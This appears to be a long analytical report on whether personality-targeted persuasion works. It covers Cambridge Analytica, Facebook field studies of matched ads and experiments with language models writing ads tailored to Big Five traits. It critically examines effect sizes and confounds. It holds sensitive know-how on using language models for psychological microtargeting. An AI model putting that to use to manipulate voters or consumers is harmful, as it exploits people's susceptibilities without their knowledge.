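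The New Mexico order is by far the largest penalty, and according to taz's *Cambridge-Analytica-Skandal* (2026), Meta plans to appeal. The court penalised Meta for deceiving users about Cambridge Analytica and privacy, according to *$25 BILLION CAMBRIDGE ANALYTICA VERDICT*, a post on Emma Briant's newsletter Maven of Persuasion. Briant, a propaganda researcher, complains in *Meta's $25B Fine Left Out Accountability for Harm From the Cambridge Analytica Data Privacy Scandal* (2026) that Meta has still largely escaped responsibility for the political use of the data. None of the penalties in the table required proof that anyone had changed their vote.

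### The EU referendum

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the 2016 Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, though many people believe it helped bring about the result. Those enquiries included a limited analysis of membership data from the anti-EU party UKIP for the campaign group Leave.EU. Kogan had given SCL data on US voters only, so nobody could have used it to target British voters.

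Some of the confusion probably comes from AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that built software and placed advertisements for SCL. It also worked for Vote Leave, another group campaigning to leave the EU. According to the ICO, it used Facebook's standard advertising tools and data supplied by Vote Leave for that work.

Academic papers still repeat the claim. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) states that the firm used data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements in both the US election and the Brexit referendum. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says that the firm advertised directly to every Facebook user in the United States, though it doesn't mention Brexit. The ICO found evidence of about 30 million matched voters, and nobody has established how many of them saw an advertisement based on Kogan's data.

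### How seriously to take it

Sceptics argue that the firm's main achievement was selling itself. The Republican analyst Luke Thompson told the Los Angeles Times that personality profiles would add only "the most marginal value" to a campaign even if they worked, and wondered why anyone would ask voters about antique cars instead of politics. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan told US senators that there was "almost no chance" the data could have helped a campaign. He argued that Facebook's own tools were better for targeting advertisements on the site by personality.

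Thompson's argument is persuasive, but Kogan's applies only to advertisements on Facebook. SCL had attached the scores to names and addresses, so a campaign could also have used them for letters, phone calls and visits, where Facebook's tools don't help. SCL evidently thought the data was worth having, since it paid for a second batch and discussed running similar surveys itself.

The ICO could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, went into which campaign. It suspected that some of the data played a part in the 2016 presidential election, and it found signs that SCL had used similar personality models with Republican National Committee data. Some of the computers it seized were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma L Briant* criticises the ICO for ending the investigation without giving Parliament the report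 it had promised on the firm's servers. Some voters may therefore have received messages based on Kogan's scores, but there is no good evidence that any such messages changed their minds.

Wylie raised a different concern when he told Michigan Public (2019) that the firm looked for people prone to paranoia and conspiracy theories to draw them towards the alt-right, a far-right movement. If so, the greater danger was that it could find unusually susceptible voters. A campaign aimed at them could do harm while barely affecting the average voter, and neither polls nor election results would reveal it. However, Wylie's claim is about the firm's aims and doesn't show that anyone was radicalised.

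The best reason to take the episode seriously is how easily the firm got the data. It paid a few hundred thousand people a few dollars each, and got the names, birthdays and tastes of tens of millions of others who knew nothing about it. David Karpf, who studies digital campaigning at George Washington University, told the Los Angeles Times that the firm was like burglars who break into a diamond vault and leave with a bag of fakes. He said that it is still a crime, and that it is still worrying that the vault was so easy to rob.

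A later campaign might also make better use of such data. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) argues that language models allow kinds of persuasion that Cambridge Analytica never achieved. A language model would have let the Cruz campaign tailor its messages to more than four types of voter, but it would not have made Kogan's scores more accurate or brought the voter file up to date.

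## How large were the effects of personality-matched advertising before language models?

There is no sign that Cambridge Analytica compared its matched advertisements with ordinary ones, but psychologists had begun testing personality matching before the firm existed. Their experiments suggest that a message matched to the reader's personality works somewhat better than one written for the opposite personality. Few compared matched messages with a good message written for everyone, and those that did found small gains or none.

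In *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for one product, each aimed at one of the Big Five traits. The product was a mobile phone, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*. The advertisement for extraverts promised excitement, and the one for people high in neuroticism promised safety. The 324 respondents rated advertisements more highly the better they fitted their own personalities.

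This is a matching effect on perceived persuasiveness, the weakest of the usual outcomes. The study did not measure whether anyone bought a phone, and it did not compare the five matched advertisements with one written to appeal to everybody.

A larger experiment did include a non-personalised message. In *The effects of trait-based personalization in social media advertising*, Winter, Maslowska and Vos (2021) showed 936 people a Facebook advertisement for either a phone or a soft drink, with one of nine appeals. Matching had little effect. People were more inclined to engage with a post that played on one of their particular susceptibilities, especially deference to authority, but matching did not consistently improve their opinion of the product. Only about 52 people saw each of the 18 combinations of appeal and product, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

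### Three campaigns on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) measured what people did when they saw matched advertisements in ordinary life. The study's three campaigns reached about 3.7 million people, and people usually cite its results as proof that psychographic targeting works.

Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers selected audiences through Likes, using a database of users' Likes and personality scores. For each page, they averaged the extraversion scores of everyone who had Liked it, then picked the pages with the highest and lowest averages. The extraverted list included "Making People Laugh", and the introverted list included the science-fiction series "Stargate". Anyone associated with at least one page on a list could see the advertisements.

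One Like is weak evidence about a person's personality, so the two audiences were not very different. Fans of the extraverted pages averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, and fans of the introverted pages averaged 0.20 below it. The researchers argue that their results are therefore a conservative estimate of what a campaign could achieve with fuller profiles.

The first campaign advertised cosmetics for a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Graphic designers made five lively advertisements for extraverts and five quieter ones for introverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to both audiences. The second campaign used the same design for a crossword app in the United States, but matched the advertisements to openness instead of extraversion. The third had only one audience, women who played games similar to the advertised one. They were more introverted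 than average, so the researchers compared the company's usual text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a version for introverts, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

| Audience | Advertisement | People reached | Clicks per 1,000 | Purchases or installs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverted | 762,218 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
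| Extraverts | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverted | 791,270 | 3.1 | 11.4 |
| Low openness | Low openness (matched) | 18,210 | 16.3 | 956 |
| Low openness | High openness | 8,926 | 12.5 | 415 |
| High openness | High openness (matched) | 29,277 | 14.6 | 478 |
| High openness | Low openness | 27,763 | 10.6 | 537 |
| Players of similar games | Introverted (matched) | 209,480 | 7.3 | 374 |
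| Players of similar games | Company's usual text | 324,770 | 5.6 | 324 |

The paper's summary reports "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases". The purchase figure comes from the beauty campaign, where 15.1 in 100,000 women bought something after a matched advertisement and 9.8 after a mismatched one. That is a gain of 54%, or one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. In all, 238 women bought something after a matched advertisement, compared with about 154 expected at the mismatched rate.

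An effect this small can be trivial for the average woman and still make a retailer's campaign much more profitable. Each sale cost about £8 in advertising with matched advertisements and £13 with mismatched ones.

In the beauty campaign, about 3.3 women in 1,000 clicked whether or not the advertisement matched their personality. The whole difference in purchases arose after the click. Perhaps matched advertisements attract fewer idle clicks. But it is odd that matching had a large effect on purchases without affecting clicks, which are a more direct response to the advertisement.

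Most of the gain came from introverts, who bought almost twice as often after seeing the introverted advertisements. Extraverts bought about a quarter more often after seeing the extraverted ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The effect was even more uneven in the crossword campaign. People low in openness installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the matched advertisement, while people high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched one. Across both audiences, matching raised installs by 31% and clicks by 38%, which is the source of the "up to 40%" figure.

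Both headline figures therefore compare matched advertisements with mismatched ones. Only the puzzle game campaign compared a tailored text with an ordinary one, and the tailored text drew 30% more clicks and 15% more installs. But the campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so it could not isolate the effect of matching. Tired people of every personality may prefer an advertisement about winding down to a loud one. Matz and colleagues say further analyses rule this out as the only explanation, but not as a partial one.

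### Who saw which advertisement?

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online advertising, raised a more serious objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, a letter to the same journal. They pointed out that the researchers had not assigned advertisements to people at random. The researchers chose an audience for each advertisement, and Facebook's delivery system then chose who in that audience saw it.

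An advertising platform chooses who sees each advertisement by predicting who is likely to respond. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (Braun and Schwartz, 2025) gives the example of a landscaping company that advertises its gardens as sustainable in one advertisement and as beautiful in another. The platform may show the first mostly to people who enjoy the outdoors and the second mostly to people interested in home decor. If the first gets more clicks, the company can't tell whether the advertisement was better or the people who saw it were more receptive.

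This could create a matching effect from nothing. Suppose that half the introverts in the beauty campaign were regular buyers of cosmetics, who would buy at a rate of 20 in 100,000 whichever advertisement they saw, and that the rest would buy at a rate of 4. If Facebook happened to show the introverted advertisements to a group that was three quarters regular buyers, and the extraverted ones to a group that was one quarter regular buyers, the purchase rates would be

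0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8

These rates are almost exactly what the researchers found among introverts, even though the advertisements in this example have no effect on anyone. Producing them requires a very uneven split, however, and nobody outside Facebook can check how uneven the real split was.

In the crossword campaign's low-openness audience, Facebook showed the matched advertisement to 18,210 people and the mismatched one to only 8,926. Two groups that differ so much in size could easily differ in other ways.

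Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for random assignment when measuring the effects of advertising. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) tested whether non-random methods could reproduce the results of 15 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook. The methods tended to overestimate the effects, and in half the experiments every method misestimated the increase in purchases by a factor of three. The study compared people who saw an advertisement with people who saw none, which is harder than comparing two advertisements shown to the same audience, so the errors in the personality campaigns may be smaller.

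Matz and her co-authors replied in a letter that Facebook's optimisation was "highly unlikely" to explain their results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because the introverted and extraverted advertisements each sold more to the audience they were meant for. If Facebook had simply found keener shoppers for the introverted advertisements, those would have sold more to both audiences. To produce this result, the delivery system would have had to find keener introverts for the introverted advertisements and keener extraverts for the extraverted ones. The result also held when the researchers adjusted for age.

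That makes the innocent explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the delivery system learns separately for each advertisement and audience and uses much more information than age. The system could also exaggerate a real effect. If a few shy women respond to a quiet advertisement early on, the system may show it to more women like them, and the final figures will then combine the advertisement's appeal with Facebook's ability to find people who like it.

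Likes also reflect people's interests. The researchers chose pages whose fans were near the average on the other four traits, but "Stargate" fans presumably differ from other women in their hobbies and tastes as well as in how outgoing they are. One of the pages used to identify people low in openness was for a game, "Farm Town", which matters when the advertised product is also a game. Some of the apparent effect of personality matching may come from matching ads to interests, which advertisers could already do.

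The beauty campaign is good evidence that matching an advertisement to an audience, and leaving Facebook to deliver it, can sell more than pairing the same advertisement with the wrong audience, which may be all an advertiser needs to know. It is weak evidence that reading a matched message makes a given person 54% more likely to buy. The puzzle game campaign is weaker evidence because it had only one audience. It therefore couldn't show each advertisement selling better to its matched audience, a pattern that would make uneven delivery a less likely explanation.

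An advertiser can't easily settle this with a better test on the platform either, because platforms have little incentive to let experimenters separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the effect of the algorithm that chose its audience (Braun and Schwartz, 2024).

### Political advertisements

Experiments with political messages avoid the problem of delivery, since the researchers themselves decide at random who sees what. Their weakness is size.

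In *Inside the Voter's Mind*, Krotzek (2019) adapted the approach of the phone experiment to a fictional congressional candidate in Oregon. After taking the Mini-IPIP questionnaire, 199 Americans each saw one of five Facebook-style posts for up to 30 seconds. The post for agreeable people was about cooperation and harmony, for example, while the one for people high in neuroticism was about threats and uncertainty. Participants felt warmer toward the candidate by 3.7 points on a 0–100 scale for each level the post's fit improved on a five-level scale, or about 15 points between the worst and best possible fit.

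Fifteen points would be a very large effect if it were real, but hardly anyone is at those extremes. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a margin of error for a single step that ran from 0.1 to 7.2 points. Krotzek defined fit as the reader's score on the trait the post targeted, and did not adjust for the possibility that agreeable people feel warmly about any candidate. Readers with a better fit were no more likely to say they would vote for the candidate.

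In *Using a Personality-Profiling Algorithm to Investigate Political Microtargeting* (2022), Brahim Zarouali, Tom Dobber and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam had an algorithm infer personality, as a real campaign would. Participants wrote a message on a website built to resemble Facebook, and the algorithm classified them as introverts or extraverts by their choice of words. They then saw a political advertisement written for their own type or for the other. In a second experiment, the advertisements also appealed to the emotions. Research suggests that introverts are more sensitive to a gloomy tone, according to DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020).

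The matched advertisements persuaded people more. Dobber told the broadcaster NOS that microtargeting would not get a supporter of the centre-right VVD to vote for the left-wing greens, but might give a wavering voter the last push towards a party.

A later experiment by the same group makes the result look less secure. Zarouali, Dobber and Schreuder (2024), in *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting*, measured the personality of the same 280 people with both a questionnaire and an algorithm. The trait this time was whether people decide by thinking or by feeling, which comes from the Myers-Briggs test rather than the Big Five. The outcomes were attitude towards the party and intention to vote for it. Zarouali and Dobber (2021), in a project description with the same title, proposed inferring personality from people's Twitter posts and treating the questionnaire as the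 gold standard.

Matching worked when the researchers used the questionnaire scores, but not when they used the inferred ones.

The obvious explanation is that the algorithm put too many people in the wrong group. An experiment with 140 people in each group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about d = 0.33 or larger. If the inferred scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.3, as they often do for written text, a matching effect of d = 0.4 would shrink to about 0.12, and detecting it would take about 1,100 people in each group. The experiment shows that an effect large enough to detect when traits are measured by questionnaire can disappear when a campaign has to infer them, but it doesn't show that matching to inferred traits has no effect. It also shows that the positive results from 2022 need repeating on a much larger scale.

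All these political experiments compared better-matched advertisements with worse-matched ones, so they cannot show whether the candidate or party would have done just as well with a single good advertisement for everyone.

### Evidence from other kinds of matching

Messages can also be matched to characteristics other than personality, and there is much more research on those. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais et al., 2022) combined 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, including their goals, values and personalities. The average effect was r = 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. With an effect of that size, the average person who reads a matched message is more persuaded than nearly 64% of those who read an unmatched one.

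Many tests support the existence of a matching effect, so it is hard to doubt, but publication bias makes its size less certain. Researchers are more likely to write up experiments that worked, and journals are more likely to accept them, so the average of the available results tends to be higher than the true effect. The problem is worst for small experiments, which reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect. Krotzek's result, for example, only just passed the usual significance threshold, and an effect half the size would have failed.

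Health researchers have found that tailoring has a small effect on behaviour. *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed materials that encouraged people to do things like stop smoking or go for screening. The materials were tailored to characteristics such as the reader's beliefs and readiness to change, and comparison groups got other materials or nothing. The average effect was r = 0.074, or a d of about 0.15. Tailoring a leaflet to someone's beliefs about smoking seems a more direct way to persuade them than tailoring it to their extraversion, so it would be surprising if tailoring to personality had a much larger effect.

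In politics, the harm from mistargeted messages may cancel the benefit of well-targeted ones. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) found that voters rarely preferred a candidate's appeal to their own group over a general message. Voters who got an appeal meant for another group rated the candidate lower, by enough to wipe out the gains. Those appeals named groups openly. A message matched to personality needn't reveal whom it is for, so a conventional reader who gets the adventurous version of the library's notice may be unmoved but has no reason to feel insulted.

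A more basic doubt is whether people respond differently to the same message, since targeting helps only if they do. Salvi and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that researchers have disputed this. The best-known evidence against such differences comes from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), who ran 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, randomly assigning 34,000 people to watch campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points.

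A small average effect could hide large opposite ones if an advertisement won over some people and repelled as many others. A campaign that could tell the two groups apart would then gain a lot. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences and found very little. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in contested and safe states, and for attacks and positive messages. The researchers did not divide viewers by personality, though, and no campaign had written the advertisements to suit a particular personality. Their experiments show that campaigns gain little by redirecting ordinary advertisements to different people, but they did not test advertisements written for particular personalities.

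In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) compared targeting with a strong untargeted alternative. They first showed people randomly assigned policy advertisements and used machine learning to work out which advertisement best persuaded which sort of person. They then showed some new participants the advertisement the model picked for them, and others the one that had performed best overall.

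Targeting outperformed the alternatives by 70% or more on average. But nearly all of this advantage came from one of the two policy issues, and choosing advertisements by more than one characteristic of the reader brought no further gain. Targeting helped less when the researchers used it to decide which issue to raise with each person. The results suggest that a campaign can do better by testing its messages and knowing one relevant fact about each voter, but they don't support buying a detailed profile.

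### What to expect by 2022

The results are easier to compare in a common unit. For purchases and installs, a standard approximation is

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

The beauty campaign's odds ratio of 1.54 converts to a d of 0.24 (its natural log, 0.432, multiplied by 0.551). The 3.7 points in Krotzek's experiment convert to a correlation of about 0.15, or a d of about 0.3, using the standard deviations of fit and of feeling towards the candidate.

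| Evidence | Outcome | Compared with | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational matching, 702 tests | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Unmatched messages | 0.35 |
| Krotzek | Feeling towards a candidate | Worse-matched messages | 0.3 |
| Beauty campaign | Purchases | Mismatched messages | 0.24 |
| Crossword campaign | Installs | Mismatched messages | 0.15 |
| Tailored health materials | Health behaviour | Other materials or none | 0.15 |
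| Puzzle game campaign | Installs | Company's usual text | 0.08 |

Most of these figures are probably too high. Publication bias affects the first two, and uneven delivery may have inflated the three Facebook results. A careful reader in 2022 should have expected a d of perhaps 0.1 to 0.25 for matched messages over mismatched ones, which is 2 to 5 points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 20. A reasonable guess for the advantage over a good generic message would have been 0 to 2 points. Both ranges assume that the campaign can measure its readers' traits about as accurately as with a questionnaire.

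There was no good evidence that matching advertisements to personality affected votes. Coppock and colleagues estimated that an ordinary advertisement shifts voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. If matching made an advertisement 50 per cent more effective, it would add about 0.35 points. A study of a close race would need more than 300,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.

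## Do messages that a language model writes for a personality type persuade better?

People tend to find a language model's message more convincing when the model wrote it for their own personality rather than the opposite one. It is much less clear that such a message beats a good generic one. *Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 paper on persuasion by chatbots, notes that tailored messages can outperform generic ones but that other large studies found little benefit over strong generic prompts.

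### Political advertisements and openness

Simchon and colleagues began with ten political advertisements written by people, chosen from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. They showed the advertisements to 440 people and repeated the experiment with 804 others. They then tested whether ratings fell as the mismatch grew between a reader's openness and the openness score that a program had given the advertisement. The coefficient b is the change in rating, on the five-point scale, for each standard deviation of mismatch.

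In two further experiments with about 800 people each, GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the February 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) rewrote advertisements for readers high or low in openness. The last column below converts b into a percentage of the scale's range. It shows how much lower a reader one standard deviation above average in openness would rate an advertisement one standard deviation below average than one that fits perfectly.

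| Advertisements | b | Loss from a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Real, 440 people | −0.07 | 3.5% |
| Real, 804 people | −0.08 | 4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | −0.01 (p = 0.057) | 0.5% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | −0.03 | 1.5% |

The effect for GPT-3 just missed statistical significance. The effect for ChatGPT was clearly above zero but less than half as large as the effect for the real advertisements. The real advertisements may have had a larger effect because they presumably promoted different causes. People high in openness tend to lean left, so they may have preferred some of those causes regardless of the wording. The rewritten versions of an advertisement all promoted the same cause, so they are a better test of tailoring.

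The study probably exaggerates what a campaign could achieve, partly because Simchon and colleagues picked the ten pairs of texts from each model that contrasted most in openness. On average, GPT-3's texts for high and low openness barely differed in their openness scores (d = 0.07), while ChatGPT's differed moderately (d = 0.51). A campaign that used every text would send out versions that were more alike than the selected pairs.

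On the other hand, the program that scored the advertisements was crude. Its estimates of people's openness, based on what they read, had correlated with their questionnaire scores at only about 0.1. Errors in the advertisements' scores would make the matching effect look smaller than it was.

The researchers also departed from the plan they had registered in advance, which was to sort the advertisements into high and low groups. They used the size of the mismatch instead, though they report that the planned analyses gave broadly similar results. The paper lists the ChatGPT experiment both as registered and as not registered.

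Simchon and colleagues compared better-fitting advertisements with worse-fitting ones, though they conclude that tailored advertisements beat "nonpersonalized" ones and extrapolate to 2,490 more people persuaded in every 100,000. Suppose a campaign has two ChatGPT versions of an advertisement, one a standard deviation above average in openness and the other a standard deviation below. If readers' openness follows a bell curve, sending each reader the better-fitting version instead of the worse one raises the average rating by about 1% of the scale. Sending everyone the same version already gives half the readers the better-fitting one, so tailoring adds only about 0.5% of the scale.

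### Which traits make a difference?

Matz and colleagues tested more traits, in seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for the two ends of a trait. Preference for the extraverted advertisement rose by 0.40 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extraversion (β = 0.40). The effects were similar for openness (β = 0.36) and conscientiousness (β = 0.29).

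When 471 people did the same, the effects were smaller: 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness. An effect of 0.29 means about 59 of every 100 people in the more extraverted half would also be in the half that leans further towards the extraverted advertisement, compared with 50 if personality made no difference.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo write advertisements for Nike sneakers. Among 192 people, extraversion and openness each had an effect of 0.19, but conscientiousness no longer had a detectable effect.

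Agreeableness had no detectable effect in any of these sub-studies. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may be easier to persuade regardless of the message. They also point out that the advertisements for agreeable people left out altruism and harmony, which such people are supposed to value. They did not test neuroticism because they expected a calm, reassuring message to appeal to everyone.

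In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line advertisements for a fictional phone, aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism. They compared these with human-written advertisements from the experiment by Winter and colleagues. Each of 400 Americans rated one of the four advertisements.

People high in openness rated the advertisement the model wrote for them 0.43 to 0.60 points higher than other people did, on five-point scales for liking the product, wanting to buy it and wanting to know more. People high in neuroticism rated the advertisement meant for them slightly lower than others did, though the difference could be due to chance. The human-written advertisements did about as well as the model's. Similarly, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference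 in persuasiveness between models and people.

The result for openness is weaker than it looks because it compares different readers of the same advertisement, and open people may be more interested in new phones. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to show that open people did not also rate the advertisements written for neurotic people higher than less open people did.

### Ratings, money and disclosure

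Most of these results are for perceived persuasiveness. Matz and colleagues also asked how much people would pay, and those effects were less consistent. In one sub-study, 192 people rated four iPhone advertisements one at a time. People who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion would pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement written for extraverts. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant.

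The most realistic test of matched against mismatched messages was also the only preregistered sub-study. Each of 320 people saw one iPhone advertisement, written for either extraverts or introverts, so nobody could compare the two. Matching improved ratings (β = 0.25), but its estimated effect on what people would pay was close to zero (β = 0.04). The uncertainty was wide enough to include a moderate effect on payment, but the extraversion result from the earlier sub-study did not reappear.

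Matz and colleagues emphasise that 30 of their 33 tests pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. The tests include messages matched to moral values and political ideology as well as personality. The researchers also dropped agreeableness and concentrated on the traits that had worked, which gave the later tests a better chance of succeeding. The results are good evidence that matching can make messages more persuasive, but they don't show that a campaign would have similar success with any trait it chose.

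The sub-study with 471 people also tested whether the effects persist when readers know about the tailoring. The researchers told one group nothing, told another that an AI had written the advertisements, and told a third that the AI had also tailored them to different personalities. The matching effects did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment was too small to establish that disclosure makes no difference, although the result is often taken to mean that. With about 157 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in β between two groups only if that difference was at least about 0.3. The effects in the full sample were 0.16 to 0.29, so disclosure could have eliminated one of them without the researchers noticing. The participants also saw both versions of each advertisement and did not learn which one was meant for them, so someone who discovers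 that a company has profiled them as an introvert might react differently.

### What does the model change?

Language models write in a fairly uniform style by default. Stanford HAI's *Today's AI Talks Like "Nobody." New Research Gives It Real Personality* (2026) describes this style as narrow, agreeable and mildly positive. Giving a model a description of the reader moves its writing away from this style, but not always in a direction psychologists would choose.

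Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, measured how models' wording varied with the target's personality. They asked 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change the mind of someone with a low, medium or high level of one personality trait on a question such as whether abortion should be legal. The models completed 9,171 of the 11,400 tasks, with Anthropic's and Meta's models refusing most often. Software then calculated the percentage of words in categories such as anxiety and achievement.

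| When the reader is high rather than low in | The model uses | Change per 100 words | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | more words about anxiety | +0.41 | 9 |
| Neuroticism | more negative emotional words | +0.56 | 6 |
| Conscientiousness | more words about achievement | +0.44 | 5 |
| Openness | fewer words about thinking | −1.76 | 2 |

These differences are small. An increase of 0.41 per 100 words means one extra word such as "worry" or "fear" about every 240 words. The averages cover only the models with a significant change, so the average for all 19 is probably smaller.

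The change for openness goes against the psychological theory, which holds that open people enjoy ideas and should respond well to words such as "think" and "know". The researchers suggest that the models may fail to capture what persuades open people, or may tend to use more intuitive language for them.

They found no important change in vocabulary for extraversion or agreeableness, yet extraversion produced some of the most consistent matching effects in the experiments by Matz and colleagues. Those experiments used older models and tested advertisements instead of political arguments, but the contrast also suggests that word counts miss much of what readers respond to. An advertisement that describes a party can appeal to extraverts even if it doesn't use an unusual number of words from any one category.

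Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to advertise a smartwatch to people high and low in openness. The low-openness version promised "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments", while the high-openness version called the watch "a timepiece of art". Ten psychology graduate students identified without error which group each message was for. But the artistic version said little about what the watch does, which is the reason most people buy one.

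Xu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 treats a personality description mainly as an instruction about style. Given the word "artistic", it produces phrases such as "explore the unknown" whatever the product. By contrast, Hirsh and colleagues started their 2012 phone advertisements from what each type of person was thought to want, such as order and efficiency for the conscientious, and then connected the product to that desire.

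The model is therefore largely writing for a stereotype. This can work if real people resemble the stereotype closely enough, as they seem to for extraversion. It fails when the stereotype leads the model to leave out reasons that would persuade almost anyone, or to appeal to something the reader would rather avoid. For example, an anxious person may not want an advertisement that dwells on danger.

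Xu and colleagues prevented some of this in their second and third experiments by holding the main features constant in the prompt. The advertisement for open readers described mobile payment as "completing a payment with a light touch at a café corner", while the other called it a convenient feature for everyday shopping.

Models also struggle to combine traits. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller profile, it wrote separate sentences for the reader's openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of one message for the whole person. The researchers therefore targeted one trait at a time, as did Xu and colleagues with GPT-4. Few studies have tested how readers respond to messages written for the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits.

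### When everyone prefers the same version

The experiments by Xu and colleagues also show that a matching effect does not necessarily make tailoring worthwhile. Their participants were young, highly educated people in China, who compared the versions written for the high and low ends of a trait side by side.

In the first experiment, 189 people read messages about a smartwatch and a flu vaccine, written for either openness or conscientiousness. Matching the message to the reader's personality made it more persuasive for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, the vaccine and conscientiousness (d = 0.64 to 0.72). The second experiment held the main features constant across messages, and nearly all the tests with 219 new participants showed a matching effect, with d between 0.32 and 0.45. In the third experiment, 210 people compared messages about five other topics, covering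 every trait except neuroticism. Of the 18 tests, 16 were significant, with d between 0.27 and 0.68.

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fixed features, which is plausible but not proven. They did not randomly assign people to messages with and without fixed features, so the samples may have differed in other ways. The effect for the vaccine and conscientiousness was actually smaller in the second experiment.

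People often agreed on which version was better, regardless of their own personality. They preferred an extraverted advertisement for a music festival, an agreeable appeal for disaster relief and a conscientious message about vaccination. Xu and colleagues call these shared expectations topic stereotypes. These stereotypes often had larger effects than matching the message to the reader's personality.

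For the festival, people's average preference was 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from the neutral midpoint of the scale, toward the extraverted advertisement. Even if the gap between introverts and extraverts was 0.68, the largest matching effect in that experiment, introverts would be only about 0.34 below the overall average. On average, they would still prefer the extraverted advertisement by at least 0.3 standard deviations.

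So the festival advertisements could show a clear matching effect even though the typical introvert also preferred the one for extraverts. Sending introverts the quiet version would make the campaign less persuasive than sending everybody the lively one. Very introverted people might respond better to the quiet version, but a campaign would benefit only if it could identify them accurately.

For bottled water, by contrast, people had no strong shared preference about how an advertisement should sound, so each version could be more persuasive among the readers it suited. Tailoring therefore seems most promising where there is no obvious best style. An organiser can check this by showing both versions to a few hundred people, without knowing anything about their personalities.

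The same thing may have happened with the phone advertisements in the study by Meguellati and colleagues. When participants could choose among all four, 58% picked one of the two written for open people. A phone company might do best by showing those two to everyone.

### Compared with a generic message

Only two of the personality experiments compared tailored messages with a generic alternative. In their last sub-study, Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire six to nine months earlier. The researchers identified which of three traits, openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, was furthest from average in each person. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote that person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. Everyone rated their two tailored advertisements and a generic one for each product.

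Among the advertisements that people saw first, the tailored ones for Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and readers were willing to spend $117 more on the trip. When the researchers compared each person's ratings of both advertisements, the advantage was about half as large, at 0.24 points and $58. The results for sneakers also favored the tailored advertisements but were not statistically significant.

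This is the best evidence that tailoring to personality can beat a generic message, but the generic message was not a strong baseline. Its prompt was "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", with no instruction to make the text as persuasive as possible. In addition, no participant saw an ad written for a different personality type. An ad for a spontaneous traveller may be livelier than a generic one and appeal to all sorts of people, in which case the gain would not depend on knowing the reader's personality.

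An advertisement for a trip can also vary more in what it offers than an advertisement for a shoe. An advertisement for Rome can offer one reader a crowded market and another a quiet museum, so some of the apparent effect of tailoring the message to personality may come from offering people different holidays.

In a harder test, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (*Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, 2026) asked 90 people to describe five moments from the past week, including their mood, what they were doing and the weather. A July 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o then wrote messages encouraging them to exercise at those moments. The model had their Big Five scores for only some of the messages, but it could use the facts about the situation in all of them.

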